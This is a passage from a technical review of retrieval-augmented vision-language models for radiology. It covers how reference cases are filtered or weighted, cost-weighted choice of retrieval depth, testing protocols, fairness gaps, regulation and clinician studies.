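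This filter prevents the system from using brain scans as references for a question about a chest X-ray. Without it, the score on open questions in VQA-RAD fell from 43.60% to 36.90%. But in an archive of only chest X-rays, every case would pass the filter. Park and colleagues saw a smaller gain on microscope slides, which they attribute to the slides all being the same type of image.

The second filter tests each candidate example by giving the model the example's image and question, along with the other candidates, and measuring the probability the model assigns to the stored answer. It keeps the 60% of candidates with the highest probabilities, provided they also do well on a score for similarity and answer style that takes less compute. Other examples from the filtered pool replace the ones it drops.

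This verification vote takes more computing but seems to help. Without it, the score was 38.70%. Letting the model rate the examples directly gave 39.95%, a result Park and colleagues attribute to the model favoring familiar answers even when their style is wrong. Keeping 70% of the candidates instead of 60% lowered the score by about one point, and keeping 50% lowered it by about half a point, a difference of at most five answers in either case.

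The vote was most useful when the archive contained errors. In the test with 10% wrong labels, *MedICL*'s score fell by only 1.2 points, to 42.40%, while plain similarity search lost 5.65 points. A model is unlikely to reproduce a label that doesn't fit the image, so the vote tends to remove it.

The vote also removes many good examples. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the vote drops 40% of the candidates, at most about a quarter of the dropped examples can be mislabeled, assuming the candidates are typical of the archive. Some of the others may be cases that the model would get wrong, such as an unusual lesion. Losing these is a serious mistake, because rare conditions are one of the main reasons to use references. Because the vote always keeps 60% of the candidates, it also drops some when all of them are good and keeps some when all of them are bad.

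A more serious limit for preventing harm is that the vote checks an example against its own image. An accurate report of another patient's enlarged heart can therefore pass easily. The problem in Idoko and colleagues' experiment was mostly of this kind, since the retrieved reports were real radiologists' reports about other patients.

### Weighting references instead of dropping them

*MR-RAG* (CVPR 2026) leaves the references in the prompt and changes how much each can influence the answer. It scores relevance using several comparisons instead of one, then uses the scores to adjust the model's attention weights. It improved accuracy by up to 6.4% over earlier methods on three medical datasets.

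An online summary of *MR-RAG* gives the details. The relevance score combines three similarities: the new image with the earlier report, the new image with the earlier image, and the question with the earlier report. The system learns how much each should count from examples of which reports made a model more confident in its answer, an approach close to the retriever training in CLARE. It then rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and changes the raw attention value a from the question to each report:

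$$a'=a+\lambda\,|a|$$

where λ is the rescaled score. Suppose three reports all start with a raw value of 2, and their rescaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The new values are 4, 3 and 2. Attention depends on the exponentials of these values, so if only these three reports competed for it, their shares would change from a third each to about 67%, 24% and 9%.

If the rescaling covers only the reports in the prompt, it removes the problem of the narrow band, because 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 also become 1, 0.5 and 0, but it treats a difference of 0.01 as meaningful. With image similarity alone, the invented patient's report of clear lungs would get two-thirds of the attention. Comparing the question with the reports could help, since a question about an effusion resembles a report that mentions one, but it also resembles a report that says there is no effusion.

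According to the summary, the better relevance score raised average accuracy from 77.57% to 81.95%, and the attention weighting raised it to 83.66%, so most of the gain came from choosing better references. In the same comparison, *MMed-RAG* scored 70.57% on the eye images, although its own paper reports 87.94% on the same collection. The two groups must have set up the system very differently, so ranking these methods by their published scores would be unreliable.

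An advantage of weighting is that a wrongly ranked report stays available to the model. But because weighting discards no reports, it can't protect a patient whose references are all misleading, and would still give the most weight to one of them.

### Using no references at all

For a healthy patient with three abnormal references, the safest choice is to drop all three. Most of these methods can't do that:

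| Method | What it needs at run time | Fewest references it can use |
|---|---|---|
| *MMed-RAG*'s rule | Similarity scores and a threshold | 1 |
| Adaptive-k | Scores for a long list of candidates | 6 |
| Tail-Aware Adaptive-k | Scores for a long list, including at least 5 below the cut | 1 |
| Agreement of findings | The new patient's findings, or a good estimate of them | 0 |
| *MedICL* | Tags for image type and body part, a small extra classifier and about five model runs per question | 6 in its standard setting |
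| *MR-RAG* | Access to the model's internal attention | All that the retriever returns |

*MR-RAG* requires access to a model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial models, which return only their answers. *MedICL*'s extra runs increase the time per question from 2.1 seconds with plain retrieval to 3.6 seconds.

*MMed-RAG*'s rule always keeps at least one report because it compares each score with the next one but doesn't check whether the first is high enough. A minimum score for the best match would be easy to add. With BiomedCLIP's scores it would probably help little, since the best-match scores of harmed and unharmed patients differed by only 0.0026, and those of harmed patients were higher.

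This also affects any statistical guarantee for the rule. A hospital could calibrate γ with the same test it uses for k, but it would not have the safe fallback of k = 0, because even the strictest γ leaves one reference in the prompt. One reference can already cause more harm than the limit allows, so the hospital would have to add "no references" as a separate option.

Another way to decide when to use no references is to check the model's certainty before looking at them, as the text system by Jia and colleagues does. A medical version would withhold references when the model's answer is probably right, but it would fail whenever the model was confidently wrong.

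Any gate that can choose zero references should be compared with a baseline that drops the references at random equally often. The earlier system had 200 helped and 180 harmed answers out of 1,000. If it ignored its references on a random half of the questions, it would have about 100 helped and 90 harmed answers. Random dropping would therefore halve the harmful rate, but it would also reduce the net gain from 20 answers to 10. A gate is only useful if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the help.

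## Weighing and testing a depth before clinical use

A statistical test can show that a depth stays within a limit on harm, but someone still has to decide whether the help is worth the remaining harm. That decision depends on how bad a new error is compared with how good a correction is.

### What a new error costs

Let c be the cost of a new error divided by the value of a correction. The net benefit of k references is then

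$$\text{net benefit}(k)=B(k)-c\,H(k)$$

With c = 1, this is the change in accuracy. Anyone who picks the most accurate depth has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a new error does as much harm as a correction does good. With c = 3, references have to correct more than three answers for every one they make wrong for the value to be positive.

References break even when c equals B(k)/H(k). For plain retrieval in *RULE*, the rates derived earlier from the results of Xia and colleagues give these values:

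| Collection | Helpful rate | Harmful rate | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 12.5% | 10.8% | 1.16 |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 19.2% | 16.0% | 1.20 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 10.7% | 19.2% | 0.56 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the references were worth using only if a new error mattered at most about half as much as a correction, which would be hard to defend. Accuracy rose on the other two collections, but a hospital that counted a new error as 1.25 times as important as a correction (c = 1.25) would still do better without references. These break-even values are rough. Even if all the questions were independent, the value for IU-Xray could lie between about 0.98 and 1.36 because of sampling error.

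The best depth also depends on c. In the invented calibration results for one to four references, the references helped 40, 72, 95 and 110 of 1,000 answers and harmed 18, 31, 39 and 52. The net benefit per 1,000 answers is:

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 41 | 56 | 58 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | −14 | −21 | −22 | −46 | 0 |

The fourth reference adds 15 corrections and 13 new errors, so it is worth adding only if c is below about 1.15. If c is above 2.44, using no references is best. Three references met the 5% limit on harm in that example, but with c = 3 they would still do more harm than good.

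A single c for all errors is too crude, though. A missed pneumothorax can become life-threatening within hours, whereas a doctor who knows about it can drain the air from around the lung. A false lung nodule usually leads to a CT scan, some radiation, a few weeks of worry and occasionally a biopsy. The CT will normally reveal the mistake, but nobody may look again for a pneumothorax that the report has ruled out. Whether the error is a miss or a false alarm matters as well as the finding, because a missed nodule may be an early cancer and a false pneumothorax may lead to a needless chest tube.

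One way to include this is to give each type of error t its own weight, w_t:

$$\text{net benefit}(k)=\sum_t w_t\,\bigl(B_t(k)-H_t(k)\bigr)$$

Suppose references remove 40 false nodules from 1,000 answers but cause the model to miss 10 cases of pneumothorax. Accuracy rises by three percentage points. If one missed pneumothorax counts as much as five false nodules, the net benefit is 40 − (5 × 10) = −10. The test used to put a statistical limit on weighted harm requires a loss between 0 and 1, so a hospital can divide every weight by the largest one to stay in that range.

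Clinicians would have to choose the weights, preferably with patients and before seeing any results. False positives and false negatives can be counted separately, as they were in a large chest X-ray study cited in the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. In that study, AI drafts had false-positive findings in 11.3% of ratings and false-negative findings in 18.5%, compared with 9.7% and 17.8% for radiologists' reports.

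### When less harm means less help

Choosing k by harm alone is useless, because k = 0 always has the least harm. The same problem can arise when choosing between two gates or two trained models, where it is harder to notice.

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, November 2026) studies a similar problem in breast ultrasound. The models first predict descriptors of a lesion, such as its margin and orientation, and then whether it is malignant. A radiologist can correct a wrong descriptor, and the model then updates its diagnosis. Like a reference case, a correction is extra information that can make the answer better or worse.

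Lai and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the right diagnosis a higher probability. Harm is the average increase in loss after a correction, and useful gain is the average decrease. They compared models trained for the average set of corrections with models trained for the worst set, and gave both the same uncorrected prediction to start from. With seven combinations of training data and three collections for testing, there were 21 comparisons. Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21, but it always lost more useful gain than it removed harm. For models trained and tested on the same single collection, the changes were:

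| Collection | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Gain lost per unit of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 2.1 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 1.9 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 1.9 |

The last column is also the value of c at which worst-case training would break even. A hospital that counted harm three times as heavily as gain would prefer worst-case training. So reducing harm isn't necessarily a mistake, but the study shows that the harm figure alone leaves out the gain lost in doing so.

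When Lai and colleagues chose a model based on harm rather than overall loss, they got the less helpful one on all three collections. The share of cases that corrections turned from wrong to right, which corresponds to the helpful rate, was 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points lower than with the model chosen by overall loss.

Harm can fall because a model responds less to everything, including helpful information. In a separate test on bird photographs, training with a penalty on harm left 8.5% of the harm from a first correction and 9.3% of the gain, nearly the same effect as ignoring about nine in ten corrections. Harm can also fall because the model starts out worse. When the penalty could also change the uncorrected predictions, harm fell for all 80 sets of descriptors tested, but the loss rose for all 80, and almost all of the increase was already present before any correction. With reference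 cases, a worse start can't affect a comparison of depths for one model, since every depth starts from the same answers at k = 0. It can affect a comparison between models, because a model that gets fewer answers right without reference cases has fewer correct answers to lose.

The study involved no retrieved cases, so it provides evidence only by analogy. Its 21 comparisons also share images and models, so they are not independent. On a reserved set of 146 cases, the result pointed in the same direction, but the confidence interval included no difference. The same logic still applies to choosing the retrieval depth k. A hospital can rule out depths that exceed a harm limit, then choose the one with the highest net benefit from the rest, with zero retrieved cases as one of the options.

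### A test protocol

Each step in this protocol responds to a failure that researchers have already measured or, in the first row, to a known statistical trap:

| Step | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Fix the weights, the harm limit and the candidate depths before seeing results | The best of ten equally good depths looks better than it is |
| Use local patients and the archive that the system will search | A guarantee for retrieved evidence fell short by up to 12.7 points on data from another source |
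| Run every question at every depth, including at least two runs at k = 0 | Plain retrieval lowered accuracy on MIMIC-CXR by 8.4 points, and answers can change without any references |
| Report B(k) and H(k) separately for normal images, abnormal images, rare diseases and patient groups | 24 of 28 normal X-rays received at least one abnormal reference |
| Repeat the test with deliberately mismatched references | Clinical F1 fell from 0.201 to 0.043 |
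| Retest when the model, prompt, retriever or archive changes | Two encoders shared fewer than one of their ten nearest neighbors on average |

The test should use the hospital's own archive at its real size. Idoko and colleagues argue that a small archive is less likely to contain a suitable match, so retrieval may be least safe at the hospitals with the fewest resources. They tested only one archive size, so they did not measure this effect. Still, a hospital with a few hundred reports can't rely on results from an archive of a million. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a general framework for introducing radiology AI, also starts with offline tests on the institution's own data, followed by a limited trial.

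Estimating a separate rate for each group takes many more cases than estimating one overall rate. To show with 90% confidence that references harm at most 5% of answers in a group, a hospital needs 45 independent patients from that group with no harmed answers, or 105 if two are harmed. If a disease affects 1% of the hospital's patients, finding 45 cases requires searching about 4,500 patients. Testing on much rarer diseases will probably require cases from several hospitals. Setting rare cases aside for testing also removes them from the archive, where they might have helped another patient.

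Mismatched references should conflict with the patient in both directions, with only abnormal reports for healthy patients and only normal reports for patients with disease. Normal reports could lead the model to miss disease. The experiment by Idoko and colleagues could hardly detect this effect, because LLaVA-1.5 already missed so much without references that its omission rate had little room to rise. The rate was 0.80 with no references and 0.78 with mismatched ones. A stronger model's omission rate could rise far more. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that records planted in the archive can also mislead such systems.

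Retesting is difficult because a hospital's archive grows every day. The hospital can freeze the archive and add new cases in batches, retesting the system before each batch goes live. It should compare the old and new systems on the same questions and count the answers that change from right to wrong. It also needs fresh test cases from time to time so that it doesn't fit k to one set of patients.

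### Do similar cases treat patient groups alike?

An archive may contain few patients from some groups, and similarity search does nothing to correct this. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, tested how the choice of examples affects differences between groups. They asked the general model Qwen2.5-VL to detect glaucoma in eye images from the Harvard collection, with eight labelled examples in the prompt. The gaps are the differences in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy:

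| Choice of examples | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 64.9% | 5.14 | 11.33 | 13.18 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.14 | 5.56 | 8.53 |
| Most similar | 65.3% | 3.21 | 4.15 | 15.03 |
| Spread over clusters | 64.7% | 1.81 | 3.63 | 12.70 |
| Balanced by group and diagnosis | 66.4% | 3.73 | 7.09 | 6.42 |

Of the three standard methods, similarity search gave the highest accuracy and the widest ethnicity gap, though it narrowed the gender and race gaps. A hospital that checked only those two gaps would have concluded that similar examples made the model fairer.

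Li and colleagues attribute the gaps to unbalanced examples, because larger gaps tended to occur where the examples came mostly from one group. But imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the ethnicity gap was much smaller with random examples than with similar ones, even though the random examples were slightly more unbalanced by ethnicity.

Chance probably explains some of the differences. The imbalance among random examples suggests that the smallest ethnic group makes up at most 7% of the patients, or about 70 of the 1,000 in the test set. Accuracy measured on 70 patients has a standard error of nearly six points, so chance alone could produce the rise from 13.18 to 15.03. The race gap with similar examples fell from 38 to 23 points when the pool of examples doubled, but it also fell from 35 to 23 points with no examples, where the size of the pool can't matter.

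The number of examples also seems to change the gaps. Going from four similar examples to eight widened the gender gap and narrowed the race gap. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the main comparison lists results under similarity search that this one lists under the balanced method, but the directions are the same under either labelling. The best number of examples for one group may therefore not be the best for another, and a single fairness score could hide the difference.

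### What regulators and radiology societies say

No regulator or radiology society seems to have issued guidance on how many reference cases to use or how much harm from them is acceptable. More general guidance is beginning to appear, at least in the United States.

In August 2026, the FDA, the US medical device regulator, asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale. Its discussion paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognizes in the paper that such devices can change through their prompts and retrieval strategies as well as their models. That supports retesting a device when its retriever is replaced,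 even if the model stays the same.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none that uses generative AI. A system that reads X-rays would probably need authorization, because software that analyzes images directly still counts as a regulated medical device, according to an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

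The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* advises hospitals to keep a list of their AI tools and versions, test each tool locally before use, and watch for declining performance. For a system with reference cases, a useful version record would also include the encoder, k, and the archive's date.

### What happens when clinicians see the references

There also seems to be no published study in which clinicians read a vision-language model's answer together with the reference cases retrieved for it. The closest evidence comes from tools that show radiologists similar cases without a model-written answer.

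*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested such a tool with 36 radiologists and 48 MRI cases. The radiologists could use their usual websites throughout. Their diagnoses were correct in 63.2% of readings without the tool and 73.6% with it. Accuracy rose for 21 cases, stayed the same for 18 and fell for 9. In three cases it fell from two correct readings out of three to none, which could be chance with so few readings per case. No radiologist read the same case both ways, so the study can't show how often the tool changed someone's right answer to a wrong one. Rumberger and colleagues say they did not evaluate whether confusing or irrelevant cases misled the radiologists.

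Results for lung disease are weaker. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), eight radiologists read chest CT scans with and without an image retrieval tool. The tool reduced reading time by 31.3%, but the diagnosis was correct in 46.7% of readings with it and 44.9% without it. The abstract reports a larger difference, 42.2% against 34.7%, but only for readings in which the radiologist looked something up. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, trainees' accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

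Similar cases may encourage radiologists to compare and think instead of accepting an answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, cites a study of 16 readers in which similar cases improved accuracy without making the readers complacent. But the tools in these studies mostly draw on cases with confirmed diagnoses, and an archive of routine reports doesn't provide that confirmation. In *Mind the gap*, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) warn that even the most similar-looking case can mislead if its diagnosis is unreliable.

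A model's written answer could also change how radiologists use the cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. So a hospital can't assume that a radiologist will catch the errors that references introduce. A false finding might be even more convincing beside a real report of the same finding in another patient.

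Each radiologist could read the same images twice, several weeks apart, once with the model's answer alone and once with the answer and its references. The researchers could then count helpful and harmful changes in the radiologist's final diagnosis, as they do for the model.
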